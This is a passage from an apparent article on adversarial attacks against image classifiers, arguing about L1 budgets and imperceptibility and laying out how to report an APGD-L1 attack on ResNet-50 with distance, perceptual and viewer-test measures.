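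Imperceptibility still matters for some attackers, despite Gilmer and colleagues' objection. The attacker who compromises a ballot printer needs faint marks, because an election official who sees them could order a hand count. The objection doesn't make L1 a better measure of whether people notice such changes. It also doesn't invalidate L1 comparisons between attacks or proofs about L1 budgets, as long as nobody presents them as evidence of security in general.

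### A worked report

Shirian and colleagues provide most of the numbers that a useful report on an image attack needs. The example below is their APGD-L1 attack on ResNet-50, with each change capped at 4 levels.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Input | ImageNet photographs, 224 by 224 pixels, 150,528 coordinates |
| L1 distance | At most 20, summed on a 0-to-1 scale (5,100 levels, or 0.034 levels per coordinate) |
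| Largest change | 4 levels out of 255 (median) |
| Effective support | About 1,770 coordinates (median) |
| Perceptual score | LPIPS 0.0049 (median) |
| Ordinary edit for comparison | JPEG at quality 95, LPIPS about 0.006 |
| Viewer test | None, so no claim of invisibility |

This attack and its uncapped version can have the same L1 distance, but they differ in largest change and effective support. Each of these two measures takes one line of code to compute and requires no human viewers.

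The JPEG figure is only a stand-in, because it comes from the August 2026 study, which used different photographs. A proper report would require compressing the same seeds, scoring them with the same version of LPIPS, giving a high percentile for every measure, and calculating everything from the saved 8-bit files.

Anyone who wants to call the changes invisible would have to add a viewer test. If the claim is that people can't tell the sample from its seed, the test should show both in random order and make viewers choose which one is altered. If half of 400 independent answers were correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 55%, which would rule out all but a slight ability to see the difference. If the claim is only that the sample looks normal, viewers should see single images, some altered and some not, and the report should include how often they flagged each kind.
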